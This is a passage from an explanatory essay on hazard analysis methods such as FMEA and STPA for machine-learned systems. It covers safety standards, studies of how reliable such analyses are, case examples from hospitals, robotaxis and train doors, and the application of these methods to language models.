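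Domino sorts whole images, which is awkward for a detector that finds four people in an image and misses a fifth. *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports that some methods that tag individual objects still calculate errors for the whole image, so it searches for failing groups among the objects themselves. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) asks people to help with the search by labelling the examples about which the program is most uncertain. So far, it has tested this on models that detect toxic text.

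*CB-SLICE* (2026) also helps to explain why a group fails. It works with models that first predict concepts people can understand and then base their answer on them. A camera model of this kind might fail to recognise a seated person, or it might recognise both "person" and "wheels" but give the wrong answer because the combination was rare in its training data. These two problems could need different remedies. The method requires a suitable set of concepts, and the paper leaves incomplete or unreliable sets to future work.

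Slice discovery can split a failure table's row "person present, not detected" into more specific rows, such as "wheelchair user present, not detected", each with its own miss rate. The analyst should test each proposed group on new images before adding it to the table. Slice discovery cannot find a group that is missing from the data, so a railway with no images of wheelchair users would learn nothing about them this way.

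### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also look for unfamiliar inputs while the system is running. *Planning for Mistakes* suggests checking for images that are very dark, blurred or low in contrast, and relying on another safeguard when they appear. Other monitors compare each input with the training data. In an FMEA, such a monitor belongs under "means of detection", and its value depends on what share of the model's misses it flags and what share of other images it flags unnecessarily. Engineers have to measure both. Suppose the model misses 100 people in a million images, and the monitor flags 70 of these misses along with 1 percent of all other images. Thirty misses remain undetected, and the train receives about 10,000 unnecessary warnings.

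A model can handle an unusual image correctly and still get an ordinary-looking one wrong. For example, a sharp, bright photo of a wheelchair user would pass a check for darkness and blur even if the model got it wrong. Sahu and Carlan suggest measuring the remaining risk by the inputs that pass the monitor but still cause failures. This figure is worth recording, but engineers learn of such a failure only if something else, such as the pressure sensor, reveals it.

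### Burton's causal model

Burton's causal model connects these measures by tracing an error from its origin to an unsafe action. The links below come from his model, and the example and measures apply them to the train door.

| Link | At the train door | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The training data contains no wheelchair users | Collect images of wheelchair users |
| Insufficiency | The model doesn't recognise seated people | Test wheelchair users as a separate group |
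| Triggering condition | A wheelchair user enters the doorway | Let staff close the doors at this stop |
| Error | The model outputs "nobody" | Compare the answer with a light barrier |
| Failure | No check corrects the answer, and the door closes | Reopen the door on contact |

Burton suggests an analysis similar to FMEA that starts from the insufficiencies and traces them back to their causes and forward to the violated safety goal. He calls the insufficiencies failure modes, a term the earlier tables used for wrong outputs. His table complements those by supplying the causes that an FMEA of the outputs would otherwise leave blank. In his analysis, the analyst also considers what could weaken each measure. For example, collecting images may not help much if the railway can find only a few wheelchair users willing to be photographed.

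The model doesn't supply the missing probabilities. Burton wants engineers to combine direct measurements of the failure rate with evidence about the model's insufficiencies and about how well checks during operation catch errors. The lower the permitted failure rate, the more precise these estimates have to be. The chain also covers only insufficiencies that somebody has found or thought of. Burton expects that, for many applications, engineers will have to restrict what the system does or where it operates to make a convincing safety argument.

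## What do safety standards require?

Burton's causal model describes what a safety argument could contain, but a manufacturer also has to convince assessors, who work from published standards. Each industry has its own standards, and the ones below don't cover railways, so suppose that a driverless bus has the same door, camera model and pressure sensor as the train.

### Road vehicles

If a bus door closes on a passenger because the door control received the wrong prediction "nobody", the cause of that error determines which of three ISO documents applies.

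| Why the door control received "nobody" | Document |
|---|---|
| A faulty memory chip froze the output | ISO 26262 |
| A programmer's mistake sent the answer to the wrong door | ISO 26262 |
| Everything worked as built, but the model doesn't recognise wheelchair users | ISO 21448 |
| Any fault or weakness inside the AI component | ISO/PAS 8800, in addition to the other two |

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers malfunctions of electronics and software. The first edition, which Salay and colleagues analysed, even defines a hazard only in terms of harm from "malfunctioning behaviour". Engineers start with a malfunction of the vehicle and rate how severe the injury could be (S1 to S3), how often the situation arises (E1 to E4) and how hard it would be for someone to prevent the harm (C1 to C3). The highest rating on all three scales gives the strictest Automotive Safety Integrity Level,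 ASIL D. Each step down in any rating lowers the level by one, to C, B, A and then QM, which requires only ordinary quality management.

For the trapped passenger, a team might choose S2 for a severe injury, E4 because the door closes at every stop, and C3 because nobody on board can release it. That gives ASIL C. If a conductor could usually release the door in time, the team might choose C2 instead, which gives ASIL B. The level is the same whether the model misses one passenger in ten or one in a million, because E describes how often the situation arises, regardless of any failure.

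The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop the system. ISO 26262 also requires safety analyses, such as FMEA, to find the faults that could cause the malfunction. It sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, and the strictest is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Software has no such target, because a bug is a design mistake and doesn't occur at random. If a model works as trained but misses 5 percent of passengers, its errors don't fit either category well.

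ISO 21448, published in 2022, applies to model errors because it covers functions that work as built but aren't good enough. It also covers misuse that engineers could have foreseen. The analyst looks for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that expose them, and an annex shows how to use STPA for this. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Analysis and redesign reduce the known hazardous scenarios. The team must test to find the unknown ones, using targets derived from the risk it considers acceptable.

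ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, adapts both standards to AI components. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO published it in December 2024 and marked it for revision in February 2026. It covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. It also applies when the AI component is itself a safeguard.

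ISO/PAS 8800 applies methods from ISO 26262 to malfunctions of an AI component and methods from ISO 21448 to its insufficiencies. For insufficiencies, it adds a causal model that follows a chain from cause to effect, as Burton's does. It also classifies root causes and sorts errors by their impact on safety. Engineers use the model to derive requirements and remedies, such as a maximum miss rate for wheelchair users on the bus. One chapter covers safety analysis of the AI system, including analysis based on test results, and another covers safety analysis of its datasets.

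ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements that would make every AI system safe enough, because the applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Each project therefore has to build its own safety argument. ISO/PAS 8800 also excludes hazard and risk analysis, leaving it to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses the word "hazard" more broadly than the *STPA Handbook*. Its 2019 edition defines a hazard as any potential source of harm and lists faulty diagnostic information among its examples, so a wrong prediction can itself be a hazard. A sequence of events may then expose someone to the hazard. The standard calls this a hazardous situation, and it may lead to harm.

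For a model that marks tumours on scans, the hazard might be a scan with an unmarked tumour. The hazardous situation arises if the doctor also overlooks the tumour and sends the patient home. The harm is the damage the tumour does before someone finds it.

The standard's explanatory annex splits the probability of harm into P₁, the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P₂, the probability that it then causes harm. Suppose the model misses 5 percent of tumours, doctors overlook 10 percent of those, and the delay harms 20 percent of the patients affected. P₁ is then 0.5 percent, P₂ is 20 percent, and the probability of harm for a patient with a tumour is 0.1 percent. If doctors come to rely on the model and overlook half of the tumours it misses, the probability of harm rises to 0.5 percent, although the model is unchanged.

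ISO 14971 applies in both normal and fault conditions, so it covers a model that works as built but still makes wrong predictions. Manufacturers may use FMEA or another method of analysis. If they can't estimate the probability of harm, they have to list the possible consequences and base their decisions on those. This rule seems sensible for a new model, because nobody knows its error rate in real hospitals yet.

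In 2023, AAMI, a US association for medical technology, and the British standards body BSI published a joint guide, 34971, on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the standard's process and adds questions and examples about data management, bias, excessive trust in the device and models that continue to learn in use. ISO took up the same subject in a second part of its own guide, ISO/TS 24971-2.

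### Aviation

Aircraft engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, a forward analysis of functions. They suppose that a function fails, for example that the aircraft can no longer determine its position on the taxiway. They then classify the effect on a scale from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The class determines the development assurance level (DAL), from E for harmless failures to A for catastrophic ones.

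The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. They had planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the drafters' presentation to the US aviation authority, describes the seventh draft. That draft covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Engineers would still need a functional hazard assessment, and they could use the standard only for components up to DAL C.

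The limit would therefore exclude a camera model whose failure could cause a catastrophe, however rarely it failed. If designers can add an independent conventional system that prevents the same accident, the model may qualify for a lower level. The limit thus encourages a second safeguard, like the pressure sensor in the door.

The drafters also call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This works only if the thresholds reflect the consequences of errors, because the detector that misses every wheelchair user would still meet a limit on the average miss rate.

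The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has published guidance in a series of concept papers. The second issue calls for a safety assessment that includes the failure modes and measured performance of the machine-learned component. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them. A June 2026 version adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, which covers advanced automation.

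These papers are not binding rules. EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period ended in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

### From a missed stop sign to a test score

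The requirement "the vehicle must stop at stop signs" still has to be turned into one that a model's developers can test. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers this step. It isn't a standard, and it is intended for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The first two stages turn the hazard into a requirement on the model.

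In their example, a car that misses a stop sign may cause a collision. The engineers first decide how many missed signs are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Suppose they allow one in 100,000 miles, and the car meets 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles. The car may then miss one sign in 5,000. How many frames the detector may miss depends on the frame rate, the braking distance and how the driving software combines successive detections. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements for the detector:

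- It detects any stop sign on the car's path in 95 percent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability that it reports a stop sign that doesn't exist is below 1 percent in each frame.
- It places the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The first requirement is ambiguous. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and processing ten frames a second has a sign within range for 40 frames. If the 95 percent applies to each sign separately, the detector may miss the sign in two of those frames, which is harmless. If it applies to all frames together, a detector that never recognises one sign in 20 would pass, although it misses 250 times as many signs as the engineers intended. At the same frame rate, the second requirement allows almost six false detections a minute, so the driving software must not brake because of a detection in a single frame.

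In the second stage, the engineers translate these requirements into terms that suit the model. Paterson and colleagues replace all three with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and how well the boxes fit the signs. The detector has to maintain this score under different amounts of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage and obstruction. The values they list for these conditions give 1,728 combinations, and the requirement doesn't specify whether the detector has to reach 0.90 in each.

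A score of 0.90 doesn't guarantee any of the three original requirements. A box can overlap well in the image while the estimated position is several metres off, and a low rate of false detections can offset missed signs in the score. Paterson and colleagues recognise that engineers must justify the threshold, for example by calculating real distances from the images. They suggest having experts review the translated requirements, or simulating a car whose detector meets them to see what happens.

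### How engineers write such requirements

Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) say in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that AMLAS gives too little detail on how to write requirements for a model or show that they are sufficient. In their survey, they found few practical solutions elsewhere. Researchers have no agreed definition of robustness, and retraining can break the link between a requirement and the model's behaviour. Labels may also be unreliable. In one experiment, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, gave the same label only 81 percent of the time. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also warn that high recall, which means that a model finds a large share of the real objects, doesn't necessarily make a system safe.

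*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for requirements. The left column below lists the template's elements, and the right column applies them to the bus door with invented numbers.

| Element | At the bus door |
|---|---|
| Context | The doorway is lit and the lens is clean |
| Condition | A person taller than 80 cm is in the doorway |
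| Metric and limit | The model detects the person at least once |
| Number of inputs | In any five consecutive images |
| Probability of failure | At most one in 100,000 door closings |
| Confidence | 95 percent |

To support the last two rows of the template by testing alone, the engineers would need about 300,000 independent door closings with someone in the doorway and no failure.

The case study concerns a car that keeps to the centre of its lane on a US highway. The hazard is leaving the lane, and its probability must stay below one in 100 million per hour. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive from this that the perception system's estimate of the car's position may not be off by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. They treat false and missed detections of lane markings as failure modes and derive four requirements for the model: an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall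 above 0.910, a precision (the share of detections that are right) above 0.995, and a limit on the position error.

The accuracy figure shows how fragile such a derivation can be. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors become more likely the longer they last, by a factor of 1.05, and conclude that at most 2.7 percent of frames may be wrong. One can reproduce this number by making each wrong frame 1.05 times as likely as the one before and multiplying 143 such probabilities, but from the 76th frame on, these values are greater than 1. Capping them at 1 raises the allowed share of wrong frames to about 24 percent, which lowers the required accuracy from 97.3 percent to about 76 percent. Shahbeigi and colleagues choose 88.9 percent, citing other safeguards and test results, but don't show how they calculated it.

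The position requirement limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but a squared error is measured in square metres. If the limit means 0.66 square metres, it permits a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the perception system is allowed. The chain of requirements is still useful because an assessor can find such mistakes in it, which would not be possible with only an accuracy target.

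### Failure modes, hazards and error rates

| Document | List of failure modes | Trace to hazards | Evidence of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Yes, through analyses such as FMEA | Yes | For random hardware failures only |
| ISO 21448 | Insufficiencies and triggering conditions instead | Yes | Test results against the team's own targets |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of the AI component and their causes | Yes, but it takes the hazards from the vehicle analysis | Yes, with thresholds set by each project |
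| ISO 14971 | Hazards and sequences of events, with FMEA optional | Yes, as far as the harm | Probability of harm, where someone can estimate it |
| EASA's Level 1 and 2 guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SAE and EUROCAE draft | Failures of functions, in the hazard assessment | Yes, through the hazard assessment | Yes, as performance thresholds |
| AMLAS | No fixed list | Yes, but it takes the requirements from the system analysis | Yes |

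All seven documents require a trace to hazards, and those written for machine learning also require evidence of the model's performance. None sets a single permitted error rate for all models, which is reasonable because wrongly reporting that nobody is there matters more at a door than in a passenger count.

The weak point is the handover from the hazard analysis to the work on the model. ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS both rely on hazards that other engineers have identified. In the earlier example, phantom passengers reopen the door of a moving bus. If the engineers responsible for the bus overlooked that hazard, the model's developers would receive only a strict limit on missed passengers. They could meet it with a more sensitive model that reports more phantom passengers. That model would meet every requirement, but the door would open more often while the bus is moving.

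## Does the analysis find the failures that matter?

A requirement can only cover hazards that somebody has listed, which is why the requirements do not cover the phantom passengers on the bus. One way to check a list of failures is to have two teams analyze the same system separately and compare their lists.

### Two teams in one hospital trust

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, had two teams in London each carry out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing. Each team had seven members, mostly doctors, pharmacists and nurses, and met four times for 90 minutes. Both teams had the same facilitator, and the researchers told them where the process started and ended. The full results are in Shebl (2010), *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and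 Effect Analysis (FMEA)*.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Highest risk priority number | 168 | 576 | – |
| Sum of all risk priority numbers | 3,589 | 11,585 | – |

None of the 17 shared failures got the same risk priority number from both teams. Giving the drug to the wrong patient, for example, scored 12 with one team and 168 with the other. The teams also ranked the failures differently, and their lists of the five worst had nothing in common. Team 1's list included a doctor not seeing the test results, while team 2 was most worried about nurses giving a dose at the wrong time or rate.

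The number of failures the hospital tried to fix would also have depended on the scores. With a cut-off of 168, team 1 would have dealt with three failures and team 2 with 34. With a cut-off of 200, team 1 would have dealt with none.

Some of the differences reflect who was on each team. Team 1 included a laboratory manager and listed laboratory analysis as a separate step. Team 2 had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews.

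The overlap allows a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The same method applied to the two lists gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 possible failures. The teams found 83 between them, so they would have missed about 64. This estimate is too low because it assumes that every failure is equally easy to think of, when the obvious ones are more likely to be on both lists. The matching was also approximate, because one team sometimes split a failure that the other had listed as one.

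Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, found much more agreement. Two teams of pharmacists at a hospital in Colombo analysed how their department hands out medicines to outpatients. One team listed 48 failures and the other 42, and the paper describes 69 of the 90 as common to both teams. The 69 must count entries on both lists, because the shorter list has 42. The paper's table combines the shared failures into 24 rows.

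The higher agreement may not mean the analysis was better. All 13 participants were pharmacists in the same department and had attended the same safety workshop a few months earlier, so they may have shared blind spots. Even so, on a scale up to 100, one team gave copying the wrong dose onto a label a score of 36 and the other gave it 6.

Even a single team can rank the same failures differently depending on how it scores them. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had a team score failures individually and then by discussion. The averaged individual scores gave a clearly different order of priority from the scores the team agreed on.

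### Comparing the list with real incidents

Because two teams can agree and both be wrong, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the London lists with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the most frequently reported failure, and in two the doctor had prescribed the wrong route for the drug.

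The teams had brainstormed without guide words, and neither had listed omitted doses. An omitted dose is the first deviation a team would identify by applying the HAZOP guide word NO to the step "nurse gives the drug". Nobody has tested whether a HAZOP team would have done better on this process, but adding a guide word takes very little effort.

The teams also rated the failures as more serious than the reporters had. Most of the teams' severity scores were between 5 and 7 out of 10, while the reports recorded no harm or minor harm. This is partly because the reporters knew how each incident had ended, whereas the teams had to imagine how it might end. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the reporters expected most of them about once a year. The teams' frequency estimates may have been more accurate, because staff don't report every mistake.

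The description of the process was more accurate. A researcher who followed pharmacists on their rounds for two weeks saw the same main steps the teams had drawn. But a consultant who reviewed the results noticed that no team had listed a failure to check for allergies or to record the patient's weight and age.

I think the London study supports using two small teams and combining their lists. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) quotes figures from the same researchers showing that an average hospital FMEA takes eight people eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 working hours. The two London teams needed 84 hours of meetings between them and found 83 failures instead of 50. Combining their scores would be less useful, since an average of 12 and 168 doesn't represent what either team thought.

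The length of a failure list is a poor measure of its quality, because a team can lengthen the list just by dividing the process into smaller steps. In the hospital studies reviewed in *Healthcare Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, the number of failures ranged from one to 388.

### Different methods on the same system

If the team matters so much, a fair comparison of methods has to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the team. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a fault tree for one, FMEA for another and STPA for the third. The students had to write safety requirements for the software.

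| Average over the three systems | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA did best on both measures but took longest. Per minute, it produced only about 10 percent more requirements than FMEA.

The three shares in the first row of the table add up to exactly 100 percent, so either no two groups wrote the same requirement or the total counts duplicates. Duplicates seem more likely, since any group analysing a train door would probably write that it must not close on a person. If so, the row shows how many requirements each group wrote, but not how many each method missed. The types of requirement are more informative, and on those FMEA is much closer to STPA.

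The experiment produced only nine group reports, written by students who had just learned the methods. It also counted requirements without measuring their importance, so a requirement that prevents a death counted the same as one that prevents a delay.

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) tests both methods on a system that brakes a car automatically to avoid a collision. Both found hazards of nearly every type. FMEA found more component failures, while STPA found more software errors and slightly more problems in how components interact. This is evidence against Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA has always found everything the older methods found. It suggests using both methods if time allows, particularly for a system that uses a machine-learned model, since such a system can have a broken camera as well as a badly designed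 interface.

### What practitioners expect

Few companies that build machine-learned models traditionally use FMEA or STPA. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people, from six companies, whose work involved the social and ethical risks of such models. Eleven were researchers and only two were engineers. The interviewer explained each method for about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for about ten minutes.

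Most liked the structure that the methods would give to their work. They thought that FMEA could easily overlook how people use a model, and that STPA dealt with this better but would require more training. They also named several obstacles:

- Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a safety review can delay a launch.
- It is often unclear who has to check a component, such as a dataset that several teams use.
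- A model is hard to divide into functions, so the first step of an FMEA is difficult.
- Nobody may know whether a harm has a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of happening, which makes it hard to score.

One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Rismani and co-authors also cite an earlier study in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine learning. Martelaro's team named similar obstacles, including the pace of the industry.

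These are first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering, so they show what might stop a company from adopting the methods, but not how well the methods work. People with more experience had mixed views too. Shebl, Franklin and colleagues, in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, interviewed 21 hospital staff in the UK, nearly all of them pharmacists. The staff found FMEA useful for identifying possible failures, but subjective and not well supported by evidence. The practitioners in the other study wanted concrete evidence before trying STPA, and the student experiment would probably not have persuaded them.

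### A robot for breast screening

MammoBot is a prototype with two robotic arms that hold a patient in position during a breast X-ray. It is meant for people who can't hold the position themselves, because staff can't support them without being exposed to radiation. Heat sensors estimate the patient's posture, force sensors measure how hard the arms are pressing, and the robot adjusts its arms accordingly.

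In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) first worked with clinicians, robot engineers and patient representatives to describe the procedure. They then used SHARD to look for technical faults and mistakes in the procedure, and STPA to look for unsafe commands that arise when people interact with the robot. SHARD is a relative of HAZOP for computer systems and uses five guide words: OMISSION, COMMISSION, EARLY, LATE and VALUE.

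The invented examples below show how the two methods could divide the work.

| Method | Prompt | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| SHARD | VALUE | The sensors misjudge the patient's posture, and an arm pushes too hard |
| SHARD | LATE | The robot reacts too slowly when the patient begins to slip |
| STPA | Given when it causes a hazard | The radiographer starts the next movement before the patient is ready |
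| STPA | Stopped too soon | The arms relax before anyone else is holding the patient |

Many of the hazards the team found came from bad timing, premature actions or people misunderstanding what the robot was doing, with no broken part involved. The team used these hazards to write requirements that make the robot depend less on people acting at the right moment. For the last row, the robot could keep supporting the patient until a staff member confirms that they have taken over.

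An FMEA of the posture sensors would probably have missed the last two rows, because the sensors may be working correctly. But the study used the two methods for different tasks, so it doesn't show which is better. The team also had no accident records to compare its list with, because the robot is still a prototype.

### The hip-fracture detector

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) combines a table of failure modes with a search through a model's actual mistakes. As in an FMEA, the auditors list how the model could fail in its clinical task and what would happen to the patient. They then look for patterns in the errors, test the model separately on different groups of patients, and try to provoke further errors with altered images.

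Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) carried out such an audit in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system for the detection of proximal femoral fractures*. The model detects hip fractures on X-rays of emergency patients and was trained on images taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The researchers compared it with five radiologists on 200 images with a fracture and 200 without, then tested it on images from Stanford in the US.

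They measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with a fracture higher than a randomly chosen image without one. In Adelaide, the model reached 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists. At Stanford, it reached 0.980. The model dates from 2022, and newer ones may do better. On these figures alone, a hospital might well have deployed it.

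The evaluation nevertheless found two obstacles to using the model safely. One was that the threshold for reporting a fracture didn't carry over to Stanford. Suppose a model reports a fracture at 50 points or more and finds 95 of 100 fractures in one hospital. In another hospital, slightly different X-ray equipment lowers every score by 10 points, and the model finds only 80 of 100. The area under the curve is the same in both hospitals because the order of the scores hasn't changed. But 15 more patients might go home with a broken hip, and walking on it can make the fracture worse. A hospital can prevent this by checking the threshold on its own images before using the model.

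The other obstacle was that the model made more errors on abnormal bones, for example in patients with Paget's disease, which makes bones misshapen and weak. Such patients are rare, so the model's errors on them hardly affect the overall result, but they are more likely than most people to break a bone. The hospital could have a radiologist check these patients' images regardless of what the model reports, provided somebody knows they have the disease.

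Any FMEA of this model would list "fracture present, not detected", and an experienced radiologist might have added abnormal bones as a possible cause. But only the images could show that the model had trouble with such bones. The FMEA table is more useful for deciding which errors to look at first, since a missed fracture usually does more harm than a false alarm.

Like the CV-HAZOP test, the audit had no second group working without the method. Researchers who only inspected the errors might have found the same two problems, so the audit doesn't show how much the FMEA contributed.

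### Failures that appear on the road

Robotaxis provide a harder test, because they drive millions of kilometres in public and their makers have to report safety defects. In the US, a software defect can lead to a recall even if the company corrects it with an update. Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several American cities, issued these four recalls in 2024 and 2025:

| Recall | Vehicles | Reason |
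|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two robotaxis hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle |
| June 2024 | 672 | A robotaxi hit a wooden pole while pulling over in an alley |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Robotaxis hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Robotaxis could drive past school buses that had stopped for children |

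Waymo's engineers may have anticipated these failures. The company says in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it uses fault trees, STPA, FMEA and its own method for the software that decides how the car behaves, but it hasn't published the resulting tables. The engineers may have listed a failure and considered it too rare to matter, or their remedy may not have worked. A later update could also have brought back a problem they had already solved.

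The first recall shows why a list can be correct and still not prevent a collision. According to Waymo, the software mispredicted the pickup truck's path because the truck wasn't pointing in the direction it was moving. "Vehicle's path predicted wrongly" is an obvious failure mode, but a team is much less likely to think of the condition that triggered it, a truck travelling backwards and sideways behind another truck, and could test thousands of ordinary vehicles without encountering it.

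Waymo reported that the software had given the pole a low damage score, meaning it predicted that a collision would do little damage. A row for "pole not detected" would not cover this, because the car can detect a pole and still treat it as harmless. The analysis would need a row about how the car uses the detection, as with the changing labels before the crash in Tempe.

Recalls can't show what share of failures an analysis finds, because a problem that engineers find through analysis and correct before the car goes into service never leads to a recall. Recalls do show that some dangerous failures get past analysis, simulation and road testing combined. A company could learn more by checking its old analysis tables after each recall and recording whether the failure was listed, how the team had scored it and what they had done about it. If companies published these records, researchers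 could compare the tables with what happened on the road.

### Language models as assistants

A language model can list many possible failures in seconds, which might help a team that has run out of ideas. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and co-authors (2023) used ChatGPT for STPA of an automatic emergency brake and of a system that manages electricity demand, and varied how closely people worked with it.

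ChatGPT was not reliable enough to do the analysis alone, but carefully organised cooperation between people and ChatGPT could produce better results than human experts. Common prompt-writing advice made no significant difference, and neither did the complexity of the system description. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so a model working alone may now be reliable enough. The findings are still a reason to compare ways of dividing the work between people and models, instead of only comparing models.

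Checking an assistant's list also takes time. Suppose the assistant suggests 200 failures for the train door, of which 150 repeat what the team already has, 40 are impossible in this design and 10 are new and real. At three minutes each, the team needs ten hours to check them all. That time is well spent if one of the 10 is the door opening between stations, but not if they are all variations on a late train.

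A language model may be most useful in place of a second team. The London teams each missed 33 failures that the other had found, and a hospital that can't spare another seven people could use a model instead. The team should finish its own list first, because people who start with the model's suggestions may stop looking for anything else. A second language model is a weaker check on the first, since the models that Kim and colleagues tested often gave the same wrong answer.

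### Do analysed systems have fewer accidents?

These studies counted failures, requirements, agreements or opinions, and none measured whether forward analysis prevents accidents. Hospitals sometimes repeat an FMEA after making changes and report lower risk priority numbers, as Shebl describes, but then the same team proposes the changes and judges them. Other studies report no outcome, including one from a neonatal intensive care unit, mentioned in *Evaluating the application of failure mode and effects analysis technique*, that carried out every step of the method.

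Directly comparing accident rates with and without forward analysis would be difficult because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a fleet of driverless trains has one serious accident per million hours, and forward analysis would halve that rate. If two such fleets each ran for ten million hours, the one without the analysis would have about ten accidents and the one with it about five. Even if the analysis did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large in its favour about one time in seven. Companies that analyse their systems carefully probably also test them more and train their staff better, so even a clear difference could have another cause.

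Researchers could more easily test the methods on systems whose failures are already known. They could take a model that has been in service for some years, give its original design to teams who know nothing about its history, and count how many of the serious failures each team predicts. One group of teams would use FMEA, another would use STPA, and a third would just discuss the design for the same number of hours. Most existing studies lack the third group.

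## Does it work for language models and AI agents?

The door detector gives one of two answers, but a language model can produce almost any text. FMEA can still be applied when the model has a narrow use, because an analyst can list the ways its output may be wrong without listing every possible output. *Planning for Mistakes* does this for its other running example, an email program that suggests replies. The chapter's list includes replies that are off topic, offensive, gender biased or slow to compute, and false replies belong on it too.

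Suppose a colleague asks, "Did you send the contract to Dr Lee?" Dr Lee is a woman, and the user hasn't sent the contract.

| Failure mode | Suggested reply |
|---|---|
| Off topic | "See you on Friday!" |
| False | "Yes, I sent it this morning." |
| Offensive | "Stop nagging me." |
| Biased | "Not yet, I'll send it to him today." |
| Late | Any reply that appears after the user has started typing |

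The false reply is the most dangerous because it looks like a good one, so a busy user might pick it without thinking. The colleague then stops asking about the contract, and Dr Lee never gets it. A list of banned words would not catch this reply, which would be true on another day. The program could offer "yes" and "no" side by side, so the user at least has to choose.

An offensive suggestion does little harm if the user notices it. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends a list of banned words, possibly with a second model that looks for offensive language. Such a list wouldn't normally include any of the words in "Stop nagging me", so only the second model could catch that suggestion.

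A late suggestion is usually harmless, because the email program works without it. But if the suggestions appear just as the user clicks on something else, and a click sends the reply immediately, the user sends a reply they never read. If a click only inserts the text, the user can check it before sending it, which also gives them a second chance to notice the false reply.

### No fixed task

An FMEA starts with a component's function, but when people can use a model for anything they like, its function changes with every user. HAZOP has the same difficulty, because its guide words describe deviations from what the designers intended.

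The analyst also can't fill in the severity column without knowing what the text is for. "Take two tablets every hour" is harmless in a novel but could be fatal on a medicine label. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts false information as a loss only if it leads to harm, which excludes a wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating.

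Some harmful outputs aren't errors. If a fraudster asks for a convincing fake letter from a bank and the model writes one, the output is what the user wanted. An analysis that started only from wrong outputs would miss this case.

### Measuring abilities first

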